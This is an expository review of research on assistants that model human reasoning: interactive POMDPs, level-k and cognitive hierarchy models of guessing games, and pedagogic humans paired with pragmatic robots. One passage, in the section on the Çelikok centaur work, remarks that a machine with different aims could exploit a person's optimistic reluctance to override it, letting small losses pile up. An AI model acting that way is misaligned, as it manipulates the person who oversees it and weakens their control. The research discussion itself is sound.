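To predict a level-1 person, the assistant has to solve that person's planning problem, which requires solving the problem of every level-0 assistant the person considers possible. With M models per level and l levels, it has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs, so ten models per level means about 100 POMDPs at two levels and 1,000 at three. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead in even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as the hardest NP problems, and no algorithm solves every POMDP with an unlimited horizon.

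Even writing down a nested belief is difficult. In the tiger problem, a level-0 belief is one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. A level-1 belief is a pair of curves over the values that number could take, one for each side the tiger may be on. A level-2 belief is a distribution over such curves. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) proved that a computable belief nested this deeply always leaves some lower-level beliefs without a probability.

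Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz therefore turned to sampling. Their *interactive particle filter* represents a belief as a set of guesses, each consisting of a physical state and a model of the other agent, whose belief is another set of guesses. For each guess, the algorithm solves the other agent's model, samples an action and an observation for that agent, and updates that agent's belief. It then weights each guess by how well it predicts what the planner observed, and replaces the worse guesses with copies of the better ones. The planner no longer has to cover every possible belief, but the number of guesses still multiplies with depth, so 100 per level means 10,000 at two levels. The filter also doesn't reduce the number of futures to plan for, so they added a second method that looks ahead only along sampled observations.

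In *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, Hoang and Low (2013) simplified the other agent instead. For their planner, I-POMDP Lite, they assumed that the other agent sees the whole physical state and thinks everyone else does too. The planner can predict that agent's actions from a stack of ordinary Markov decision processes, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of levels. They compared the two planners in a competitive game with 10 states, 3 actions and 8 possible observations, against one opponent that saw only part of the state and another that saw all of it.

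| Planner | Steps ahead | Planning time | Score, opponent sees part | Score, opponent sees all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP | 2 | 177 seconds | 13.3 | −37.9 |
| I-POMDP | 3 | out of memory after 10 hours | – | – |
| I-POMDP Lite | 1 | 0.02 seconds | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| I-POMDP Lite | 3 | 0.45 seconds | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 24 seconds | 17.4 | 24.7 |

The I-POMDP planner assumed an opponent that could not see everything, and it lost heavily to the opponent that could. Even against the opponent it was built for, it did worse than I-POMDP Lite because it could not plan far enough ahead. Hoang and Low also proved that the loss from using I-POMDP Lite grows at most in proportion to the error in predicting the other agent's actions.

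However, this shortcut gives up the main benefit that nesting offers an assistant. The model can include people who are wrong about the assistant, but it predicts their actions only from the current physical state, so nothing the assistant does in the model can correct their beliefs.

Learned inference reduces the computation needed to search nested beliefs without removing them from the model. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, trained neural networks to propose a few likely hypotheses, then used the I-POMDP to weigh them. In one test, an observer watches Alice try to put two blocks together and has to work out whether Bob is helping or hindering her. Bob does not know Alice's goal either, so the observer has to infer what Bob infers about it. Alice has 45 possible goals and Bob has two, which makes 90 combinations. With six samples,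 the method was about as accurate as a search of all 90. The network alone identified Alice's goal only 17% of the time, which was enough because its proposals only had to be better than random.

In Jha and colleagues' second test, drivers met at a junction where buildings and other cars blocked their view. A driver might honk after inferring that another driver had not seen them. A network trained to predict actions directly, without nested reasoning, never predicted a honk correctly. Nine samples did about as well as the 72 needed for exact inference. The study modeled nested reasoning only up to level 2, and all the drivers and builders were simulated.

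Researchers have since used the same structure elsewhere. *AutoToM* (2025) builds interactive states to answer questions about what one character thinks another believes. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) puts the other agent's likely plans, observations and changes of belief into a single search tree. The review *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) lists a few attempts to build such recursion into language models and says this remains a challenge because the models are black boxes.

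### People who respond to an imagined assistant

Another way to limit the cost is to decide in advance what people think of the assistant. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, studied a machine that proposes each action and a person who either lets it happen or overrides it, at a cost c to themselves. They assume that the person is optimistic: whatever the machine is proposing now, the person expects it to agree with them from the next step on. Such a person overrides the machine exactly when

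V − Q(a_R) > c

where V is the value they expect from their own best plan, and Q(a_R) is the value they expect if the machine's action goes ahead and their own plan resumes afterwards. This is a best response to a machine that exists only in the person's mind.

The machine has to use the person's overrides to learn both c and how the person sees the task. Its problem is a *Bayes-adaptive POMDP*, a POMDP whose hidden state also includes the unknown parameters of the problem, so planning includes learning them. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz had doubted that an I-POMDP could simply be turned into an ordinary POMDP, because the rule for the next state would have to contain the solutions to other agents' planning problems. Çelikok and colleagues avoid that difficulty by ending the recursion at the imagined machine, which lets them work out in advance how each kind of person would respond.

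In one simulation, a person wants a car to take them to a vegan restaurant, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The person values a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + γt) of its full worth, so with a large γ they plan to drive past the shop but give in when they get close. A detour that avoids the shop takes two extra steps. Overriding the car carries a penalty c. If c is 0.2 or less, the person takes over whenever they disagree and ends up with the doughnut. If it is between 0.21 and 0.4, they reject the short route but accept the detour, and above 0.4 they let the car take the short route. The car didn't know γ or c at first. When c was in the middle range, it tried the short route, the person overrode it, and it took the detour in later episodes.

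In a second simulation, the person believed that ordinary moves failed 55% of the time and diagonal moves always failed, when the true rate was 10% for both. The machine inferred the person's beliefs after about 10 of the 100 steps. It did better than both the person alone and a machine that ignored those beliefs. When the machine instead started with the false rates and the person knew the true ones, the machine learned from the overrides to act almost as well as the person.

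The same optimism leaves people open to manipulation, because they judge each action as though it were the last one they would disagree with. If the penalty for overriding is 0.21, they will allow ten actions in a row that each lose them 0.2 by their own estimate, for a total loss of 2. In these simulations, the machine usually had the better view of the task and used the person's optimism to the person's benefit. A machine with a worse view or different aims could exploit that optimism and leave the person worse off.

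Çelikok and colleagues also describe a case in which the machine is right but cannot help because the person holds a mistaken belief. A rover has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones. The machine knows that the rover's sensor works well from a distance, but the person thinks it is poor and refuses to collect a rock based on a distant reading. Repeated readings would eventually convince them. Suppose the sensor is right 95% of the time and the person thinks it is right 55% of the time. Starting from even odds, one "good" reading makes the machine 95% sure that the rock is good. The person needs 15 more "good" readings than "bad" ones to be as sure, so driving to the rock may be quicker.

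All of this evidence comes from simulated people who fit the assumed model. Çelikok and colleagues call optimism one of many possible models of the person and suggest, as a next step, modeling people who adapt to the machine.

### Training with partners who adapt

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with real people. It treats teamwork between a human and a machine as a level-2 I-POMDP, but replaces the explicit recursion with training in stages. Two players in a version of the cooking game Overcooked have to settle on one of three recipes without talking. The researchers first trained level-1 partners to adapt to a set of fixed level-0 robots. They then froze these partners and trained a level-2 robot to work with them.

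Six robot designs trained in the usual way, with fixed partners only, succeeded in 35% to 63% of games with partners who adapted. After training with adaptive partners, the same designs succeeded in 68% to 92% of games, and the gain was statistically significant across partners for four of the six. The level-1 partners had learned to wait until the other player committed to a recipe. If the robot also waited, the pair could get stuck. The level-2 robot learned to commit first and let its partner follow.

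Twenty-five people then played with the level-2 robot and with PACE, the strongest of the earlier methods. They delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with the level-2 robot and 52.0% with PACE. Their success rate rose over the five games of a round with the level-2 robot but stayed flat with PACE. The simulated tests are weaker evidence, because the test partners came from the same training procedure as the robots' practice partners.

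The frozen partners are fixed policies with memory. Biswas and colleagues accept that a robot with a generic hidden variable for its partner could learn that the partner adapts, but they argue that standard training gives it no reason to. Their results support this, since the same designs improved when only the training partners changed. The robots had mainly lacked practice with people who respond to them, rather than a way to represent such people. The players had no private goal to convey, because any of the three recipes would do as long as both players chose the same one. Biswas and colleagues leave hidden goals, the defining feature of an assistance game, to future work.

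## How many steps ahead people reason about others

An assistant that models people's reasoning about it has to decide how many steps that reasoning takes. Each extra step multiplies the computation, so it matters whether people stop after one. Economists have studied this question since the 1990s, mostly with games in which students compete for a small prize.

### Counting steps in a guessing game

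In the standard test, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50, so they guess 33.3. Someone who expects the others to guess 33.3 guesses 22.2, and the next step leads to 14.8. If everyone kept going, they would all arrive at 0, which is the game's only *equilibrium*, the only set of guesses where nobody could do better by changing their own.

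This way of thinking is called *level-k reasoning*. A level-0 player does not reason about others, and researchers usually assume that it picks at random. A player at a higher level k gives the best response to a player at level k − 1, so in this game the level-k guess is 50 × (2/3)^k. These levels are numbered one higher than the I-POMDP's, because a level-0 I-POMDP agent already plans while treating others as noise, which makes it a level-1 player here.

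In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people. The average first guess was 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Almost half the guesses were close to 33.3 (one step of reasoning) or 22.2 (two steps), and no more than a tenth reflected three or more steps. The best guess would have been about 25, so people who took two steps did well, while a perfect reasoner who chose 0 would have lost.

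Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. Guesses fell steadily, and in one session the median dropped from 33 to 10. When Nagel measured each guess against the previous round's average, the most common depth was still two steps. People were reasoning about as far ahead as before, but from a lower starting number.

It is hard to tell from one guess how a person arrived at it. Someone might rule out everything above 66.7, because two thirds of the average can never be higher, and then expect the others to guess anywhere below that. They would also guess 22.2, but without imagining a level-1 player. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed 16 games in which such ways of reasoning lead to different guesses. Each player had their own range of numbers and aimed for their own multiple of their partner's guess. The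 88 participants had a new partner for every game and saw no results between games.

Of these, 43 gave exactly the number that one method predicts in at least 7 of the 16 games, although they had between 200 and 800 numbers to choose from. Twenty matched level 1, twelve level 2, three level 3, and eight the equilibrium. Chance can't explain such precise matches, so at least some people reason this way. The researchers also recorded which ranges and targets people looked up on the screen. With that information, they could reliably classify 55 people. The other 33 fitted none of the methods well.

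### A distribution of levels

Level-k players expect everyone else to be exactly one step behind them. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that people expect a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of the population that takes k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. The formula follows from assuming that each further step is harder to hold in memory, so that the ratio f(k)/f(k − 1) shrinks in proportion to 1/k. A person who takes k steps knows the relative shares of the lower levels but overlooks anyone who thinks as far as they do or further. Their belief about the share of people who take h steps, for h below k, is

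g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

With τ = 1.5, a person who takes two steps believes that 40% of the others guess at random and 60% guess 33.3. This person expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7. The table compares the two models and leaves out the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.

| Steps | Share of people at τ = 1.5 | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
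|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, guesses level off above 20 because even people who reason the most steps ahead expect some others to guess at random. Reasoning beyond two or three steps therefore barely changes a person's guess.

The model's main strength is prediction. Camerer and colleagues forecast play in each of five collections of games, using a τ estimated from the other four. Their forecasts had smaller errors than the equilibrium predictions in all five. In one collection, the mean squared error was 0.024, compared with 0.137 for the equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value of τ for untested games. At that value, 81% of people take two steps or fewer, and an assistant built as a level-2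 I-POMDP can represent all of them.

But τ varies a good deal. Across 24 guessing contests, it ranged from 0 to 4.9, with a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. It was 1.0 for chief executives and 3.7 for game theorists. In one series of experiments, the estimate was 1.0 when the target was 0.7 times the average but 0 when the target was 1.3 times the average, apparently because people did not see that they should choose very large numbers.

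### Does a person have a level?

A designer could add the level to the human's type, as a hidden variable drawn once, like the goal. The assistant would infer it from early behavior and rely on it from then on. This works only if each person keeps the same level from one task to the next, which a stable population average does not show.

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested this with 116 students. Each student played six of the guessing games that Costa-Gomes and Crawford had used and four new "undercutting" games, without seeing any results. In the simplest undercutting game, two players each pick a number from 1 to 7. A 4 beats any higher number, 3 beats 4, 2 beats 3, and 1 beats 2. A level-1 player picks 4, because it beats three of the seven numbers. A level-2 player picks 3, a level-3 player picks 2, and players at higher levels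 pick 1.

The overall spread of levels was similar to that in earlier studies, but a student's level in the undercutting games did not correlate with their level in the guessing games. If Ann had a higher level than Bob in the undercutting games, she was no more likely to be ahead of him in the guessing games. Levels were moderately stable across the undercutting games but not at all stable across the guessing games. Tests of intelligence, memory and reading emotions generally did not predict students' levels.

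This seems to contradict the precise matches that Costa-Gomes and Crawford found in the same kind of guessing game. Georganas and colleagues suggest that the earlier study's longer instructions, and a test participants had to pass on working out best responses, may have prompted people to reason in levels. Georganas and colleagues also tried a guessing game in which one number was best whatever the opponent did. Very few people chose it, and play barely changed, which suggests that many of them weren't working out best responses. On this reading, level-k is one of several methods that people use, and the situation influences which one they pick.

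Their formal model makes a person's level a function of the game and of what the person knows about the opponent. A level drawn once is the special case in which this function is constant. If the function can take any form, the model can fit any behavior but can't predict behavior in one game from behavior in another. Prediction requires some restriction, such as that people keep the same ranking by level across games, but the experiment found no such ranking across the two families of games.

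### Levels that depend on the opponent

Beliefs about the opponent can change a person's level within a single game. In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) had 329 undergraduates play the two-thirds game in groups of eight. Some played against each other and guessed 35.1 on average. Others played against seven economics graduate students trained in such games and guessed 28.6 on average. A third set played against seven computers that picked at random. The best guess against the computers is 31.8, allowing for the player's own effect on the average.

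Against the computers, 49% of people gave roughly the level-1 answer. Among those who played each other, 25% were at level 1 and 26% were at level 2 or 3, so about half of each group took at least one step. It seems that people who would reason two or three steps ahead against other people take only one against computers that pick at random, because they don't need more.

To see how each person's guesses changed, the researchers asked another 54 students for eight guesses at once, one for each possible mix of computers and graduate students. As graduate students replaced computers in the mix, 43% of the 54 students lowered their guesses steadily, and 44% changed theirs erratically. Most of the rest gave the same number every time.

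| Graduate students among the seven opponents | Average guess, steady group | Average guess, erratic group | Average guess, all 54 | Fitted τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3 | 46.4 | 38.6 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 29.1 | 42.6 | 34.8 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 23.8 | 45.3 | 33.8 | 1.28 |
| 7 | 16.2 | 45.4 | 30.8 | 1.62 |

The fitted τ doubled even though the people and the rules were the same. An observer who saw the steady group play only against computers would have put them at level 1 and expected guesses of about 33 against the graduate students, but their average was 16.2. The erratic group is a different problem for an assistant, because no level above 0 describes them in any of the eight cases.

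People may also think further when more is at stake. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) propose that people act as if they weighed the effort of reasoning, which depends on their ability, against its possible gain, which depends on the payoffs. A person's choice then depends both on how many steps they can reason and on how many they think their opponent can. Someone who could take three steps might take only one because little is at stake, or because they expect a simple opponent. Camerer and colleagues report a comparison that fits this account, in which the estimated τ roughly doubled when the prize in a guessing game rose from $1 to $4 per person per round.

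### Playing against a language model

If people adjust to graduate students and to random computers, they may also adjust to an AI. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-person version of the two-thirds game for a prize of £3. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the language models, and the share of students who chose 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

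The average doesn't show how the students' views of the language models differed. Half the students guessed lower against the models than against people, but more than a third guessed higher. Eleven chose 0 against the models. Six of them explained that the models could reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. Level-k cannot represent the expectation of cooperation, because it counts steps of reasoning and ignores whether the other player means to help. This omission matters more for an assistant, which is supposed to help, than for a rival in a guessing game.

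Both models in fact guessed 50, the average guess of a player who doesn't reason about others. The students' mistake did no harm here, because any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. It could do harm in an assistance problem, where someone who overestimates an assistant's insight may not bother to tell it what it needs to know.

The evidence for the shift is only moderately strong. The students always played the language models after playing people, so some of them may have understood the game better by then. Practice could have mattered most in the one session that began with this version of the game. Without that session, the gap between the averages shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. Choices of 0 still rise from 5.6% to 16.7%, but this increase falls just short of significance. The models were ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which are far weaker than current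 ones, and people may expect something different from an AI now.

HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes guessing games in which language models, including ChatGPT and Claude, expected human opponents to play more logically than people did. The models often lost by playing "too smart", whether they were told to expect first-year students or experienced scientists. An assistant that relies on such a model to predict its user could therefore start by assuming that the user reasons more steps ahead than they do.

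### When an assistant carries a level over

An assistant that treats a user's level as fixed will carry its estimate from one task to another, or pass it on to the assistant that replaces it. Suppose the old assistant started with even odds between levels 1 and 2, and each of the user's choices was four times as likely at level 1 as at level 2. After five choices, the odds on level 1 are 1,024 to 1. The user then gets a new assistant, expects it to be cleverer, and begins to act at level 2. If each choice is now four times as likely at level 2, a new assistant that inherits the estimate needs five choices to get back to even odds and a sixth to become 80% sure of level 2. An assistant that starts from even odds is 80% sure after one choice.

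Until the first of these assistants corrects its estimate of the user's level, it also misreads the user's goal, because it interprets every choice using the wrong policy. More data from the old task would make the problem worse, because the assistant would be even more confident in a level that no longer applies.

A designer can still use levels without assuming that each person has only one. For a new task, the assistant can reasonably start from the population's distribution of levels. It can then keep a separate estimate for each kind of task and update it as the person acts. It should carry an estimate over to another kind of task only where data show that levels persist, as they did to some extent among the undercutting games. The designer should also check the starting distribution with people using the actual assistant, because most of the evidence comes from students playing against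 rivals, whereas an assistant is meant to help its user.

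## Humans who act so as to be understood

In an assistance game, both players want the same outcome, so a person who thinks about how the assistant will interpret their actions has a reason to make their goal clear, unlike a rival in a guessing game. A *pedagogic* human chooses actions partly to show the assistant their goal. A *pragmatic* assistant assumes the person is choosing actions this way, while a *literal* assistant assumes the person is simply doing the task.

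Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement but not whether it may cross the grass. It watches someone stay on the pavement. If the grass were allowed, a person who was just walking would use either route equally often, so a robot that started with even odds should now be two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden. A teacher would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed, so if the person is teaching, the robot should be certain that the grass is forbidden. A literal robot assumes the person is just walking, so it remains unsure even when a teacher has shown it the answer. A pragmatic robot assumes the person is teaching, so after watching an ordinary walker it may become certain that the grass is forbidden when it is actually allowed.

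### Doing a task and showing it

People behave differently when they know someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) asked online participants either to do a task or to show it to a partner. In the first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. For two of the goals, one route revealed the destination earlier than the others. People who were showing the task took that route in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing it, even though reaching the goal would have identified it anyway.

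In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles in three colors. Each color was either safe or lost them 2 points, which made eight possible rules. The participants knew the rule. Those doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it detoured over safe colors and walked back and forth across them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those doing the task. The detours lost no points, and both groups scored about the same.

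Ho and colleagues model the showing group as choosing a route with probability

P(route | rule) ∝ P_observer(rule | route)^α

where P_observer is the belief of someone who assumes that the person is just doing the task, and α sets how strongly the person favors informative routes. This model fitted the people who were showing better than a standard planning model did, and the standard model fitted the others better. The two groups crossed the same tiles under the same rules, so a designer who estimated a fixed human policy from one group would mispredict the other.

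### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a building game to show what a literal assistant can lose. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The human adds one more, then the robot adds the last. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

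The analysis has four steps, each of which builds on the one before:

1. A *plain human* (H0) acts as if alone. For the low shape they add a block at the side. For the tall shape they choose the side or the top with equal probability.
2. A literal assistant (R1) assumes that it is watching a plain human, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that classic inverse reinforcement learning is the best response to such a human.
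3. A pedagogic human (H2) predicts how the literal assistant will respond to each possible action, and picks the action with the best combined result.
4. A pragmatic assistant (R3) assumes that it is watching a pedagogic human.

Suppose the human wants the low shape, and the literal assistant gives that shape a prior probability of b. The human adds a block at the side. A plain human would always do this for the low shape and half the time for the tall one, so the new belief is

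b′ = (b × 1) / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the highest probability the literal assistant can assign to the low shape. If it allows for human slips, the side block is weaker evidence and the probability is lower.

For b = 0.25 the ceiling is 0.4. The assistant still gives the tall shape a higher probability, so it completes that shape by putting its block on top. If the human starts with a block on top, which a plain human would never do for the low shape, the assistant rules out the low shape and completes the tall one by adding the missing block at the side. The human gets the wrong shape either way. The same happens for any b below one third, because the ceiling is then below one half.

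More generally, suppose k actions are equally good for the true goal, and those k are among m actions that are equally good for the only alternative. If the human takes one of the k, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). If the two goals have exactly the same good actions, the assistant learns nothing.

The pedagogic human takes the assistant's response into account. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the literal assistant make occasional mistakes, choosing an action with probability proportional to e raised to β times its expected payoff. At b = 0.25 and β = 1, the human faces these prospects:

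| Human's block | Assistant adds side | Assistant adds top | Payoff if human wants low | Payoff if human wants tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 40% | 60% | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | 88% | 12% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the low shape now does better to place the block at the side, and one who wants the tall shape does better to place it on top. A plain human who wanted the tall shape would have been indifferent between the two. A pragmatic assistant that knows the human chooses this way becomes certain of the goal after one block, whatever its prior, and the pair always build the right shape.

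The human prefers one action only because the literal assistant makes mistakes. If the literal assistant always took its best action, both human actions would lead to the tall shape and the human would have no reason to prefer either. At β = 10, the right block is better by only 0.04. A perfectly rational human acts on any difference, but a real person might not notice one this small. The pragmatic assistant's certainty also depends on the human being perfectly rational. If the human instead chose with the same kind of noise, then with the payoffs in the table, the pragmatic assistant's belief in the low shape after a side block would be 0.40 at a human β of 1, no better than the literal ceiling, and 0.55 at a β of 2.

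### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the pedagogic human and the pragmatic assistant form the best possible pair, with no need for further rounds of reasoning, under two conditions. Every goal must have at least one best action for the pedagogic human, and no other goal may share it. That action must also be one the human could have started with, without losing reward, if the assistant had already known the goal. The pair then get as much reward as two players who both know the goal from the start, which is the most any pair can get. The time needed to check these conditions and find the policies grows with the number of goals times the number of actions on each side, about the same as for planning with a known goal.

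Few large problems will meet these conditions. Each goal needs its own action, so there can't be more goals than human actions. The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues faced far more possible houses than there were actions, and it couldn't infer from a single block which house the player wanted. In the paperclip example, the human gives up 0.02 on their own items to send a better signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for later work the case in which one action is best for several goals, and so narrows down the possible goals without identifying the right one.

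### Teaching over several rounds

An earlier paper, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), handled longer tasks by searching directly for a pair of policies that fit each other. In its model, the human chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to β times the action's value to the pair. That value depends on how the robot will interpret the action, and the robot interprets it using the same probabilities. The algorithm searches for values and interpretations that agree with each other.

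In one example, a robot wrongly believes that its user wants salad rather than soup. The user waits one turn. A pragmatic robot infers soup, because someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to chop spinach. A literal robot continues to believe the user wants salad. In simulations with four recipes, pedagogic humans and pragmatic robots cooked the right meal 97% of the time at β = 5, compared with 46% for plain humans and literal robots. With very erratic humans, at β = 1, the figures were 29% and 24%.

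*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* made such calculations much faster. Each backward step of its planning algorithm is a *Bellman update*, which computes the value of a plan from the values of its continuations. The robot's plan σ consists of an action a_R now and a continuation σ(a_H) for each action the human might take. If V is the value of a plan when the state and goal are s, the generalized update is

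Q(s, a_H) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) × V(s′, σ(a_H)), summed over s′

V(s, σ) = R(s) + γ × Σ π_H(a_H | Q) × Q(s, a_H), summed over a_H

where T gives the probability of each next state, R is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The first line gives the worth of each action to a human who can foresee the robot's response. The second averages over what the human will do, where π_H can be any rule that turns those values into probabilities.

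With two ingredients and three recipes, the new method planned in 0.11 seconds, while a coordinator that searches through the human's decision rules took 395 seconds. The coordinator ran out of memory at four recipes, but the new method solved six in 0.3 seconds.

The same paper paired each kind of simulated human with each kind of robot in a game with four recipes. The table gives the share of meals that were correct. "Slips" means the human sometimes picks a worse action.

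| Actual human | Pragmatic robot, expects no slips | Pragmatic robot, expects slips | Literal robot, expects no slips | Literal robot, expects slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, no slips | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic, slips | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Plain, no slips | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Plain, slips | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The human's behavior mattered more than how the robot interpreted it. When the robot mistook teaching for ordinary action, the error did no harm if the robot expected no slips, but it spoiled a quarter of the meals if the robot did expect them. Humans who weren't teaching and sometimes slipped did best with the robot that assumed both of these things about them.

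A pilot study with 12 people had similar results. The researchers told participants which robot was pragmatic, meaning it was designed to treat their actions as teaching, and which would only observe. The pragmatic robot did clearly better only on the hardest version of the task, with five recipes, though ten people preferred it. Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots. If people teach whichever robot they are given, a designer could model them with a fixed policy after all, as long as it is a pedagogic one. But the sample was small, and ten participants had a technical background.

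### When plain action is taken for teaching

Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is safer. Writing J for the expected reward of a pair, as before, they proved that in any game with a shared reward

J(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ J(pedagogic, literal) ≥ J(plain, literal) ≥ J(plain, pragmatic)

with the human named first. The outer two inequalities hold because each assistant is the best response to the human it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic human, by definition, does at least as well with a literal assistant as a plain human does. It follows that taking teaching for plain action is never worse than taking plain action for teaching.

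The block example shows this. At b = 0.25, with perfectly rational players, the chance of building the wrong shape is:

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 25% | 0% |
| Plain human | 25% | 37.5% |

The literal assistant always builds the tall shape, so it fails everyone who wants the low one. The pragmatic assistant fails the half of plain humans who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side.

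Milli and Dragan then tested both assistants on the recordings from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. Each assistant watched a person's route and guessed which of the eight rules applied. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal assistant did with people who were teaching. The pragmatic assistant should have done better than the literal one with people who were teaching, but it did slightly worse. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the pragmatic assistant had no advantage with real teachers.

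The literal assistant did better with real people partly because some of those asked to teach didn't teach the way the pedagogic model assumes. That model was the better fit for only 70.0% of them, while the plain model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 30% of the teachers acted plainly, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pragmatic assistant would still have been ahead after that drop, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways, which the literal assistant handled better.

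A mixture of the plain and pedagogic policies predicted the teachers' actions far better than either alone, but an assistant that used the mixture was no better at guessing the rule. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring goals. Three people have goal 1, and two of them do X while one does Y. Six people have goal 2, and two of them do Y while four do Z. An accurate model assigns Y a probability of 1/3 under each goal, so Y reveals nothing about a person's goal if both goals start out equally likely. A worse model raises the probability of Y under goal 2 to 2/3. This makes the observed actions four times less probable, but the worse model assigns probability 4/27 to the correct goals of the three people who did Y, compared with 1/8 for the accurate model.

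The worse model does better here only because its error offsets a wrong prior, since goal 2 is actually twice as common. The tile experiment used all eight rules, so a wrong prior is an unlikely explanation there. A model can also predict better by capturing habits unrelated to the goal.

### Does responsiveness answer the objection?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, "regardless of modeling accuracy", a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control over the outcome. They tested their method in the block-building simulation but not with people.

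In the block example, whether the pragmatic assistant does better than the literal one depends on the share of humans, t, who are pedagogic rather than plain. For b below one third, the literal assistant builds the wrong shape with probability b, and the pragmatic one with probability (1 − t)(1 − b)/2. At b = 0.25, the pragmatic assistant is better if more than a third of humans are pedagogic. At b = 0.1, more than 78% would have to be. With Milli and Dragan's figure of 70%, the pragmatic assistant is better when b is between about 0.13 and one third, and worse when b is lower. For b above one third, the two assistants act identically. The extra control therefore matters only when the assistant starts out expecting the other goal, and the more strongly it expects that goal, the more often it misreads plain humans.

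These averages leave out one advantage of the pragmatic assistant. Someone who gets the wrong shape from it can start with the top block next time, whereas nothing they do will get the low shape from a literal assistant with a low prior, however well they understand it. To benefit, people have to discover how the assistant interprets their actions, and several interpretations may be consistent. Fisac and colleagues point out that a blue button could mean "fetch the red object" if both players expected it to.

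People in the tile experiment could not discover this, because they received no feedback and never saw the assistant's guesses. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people did see the guesses. Forty-eight people had to get a robot to reproduce a pattern by placing a few of the pattern's symbols on a grid, and the robot displayed its best guess after each one. They needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with a pragmatic robot than with a literal one, and 77% found the pragmatic robot easier. They also needed fewer symbols with practice. Some learned to mark only the corners of a pattern for the pragmatic robot, while the literal one needed blank squares marked as well.

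Similar results came from studies in which people gave example strings to a program that had to infer the text pattern they had in mind. In a test with eight people, a pragmatic program found the right pattern 94% of the time and a literal one 66% (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, 2024). *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023) also found that the pragmatic version performed better and gave users a better experience.

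But in all three studies, people's only task was to communicate. Placing a symbol served no other purpose, so the assistant had no ordinary action to mistake for teaching. The results support a pragmatic reading of examples, corrections and instructions from people who want to be understood. They don't show that an assistant should read the same intent into everything it sees someone do at work, which was Milli and Dragan's concern.

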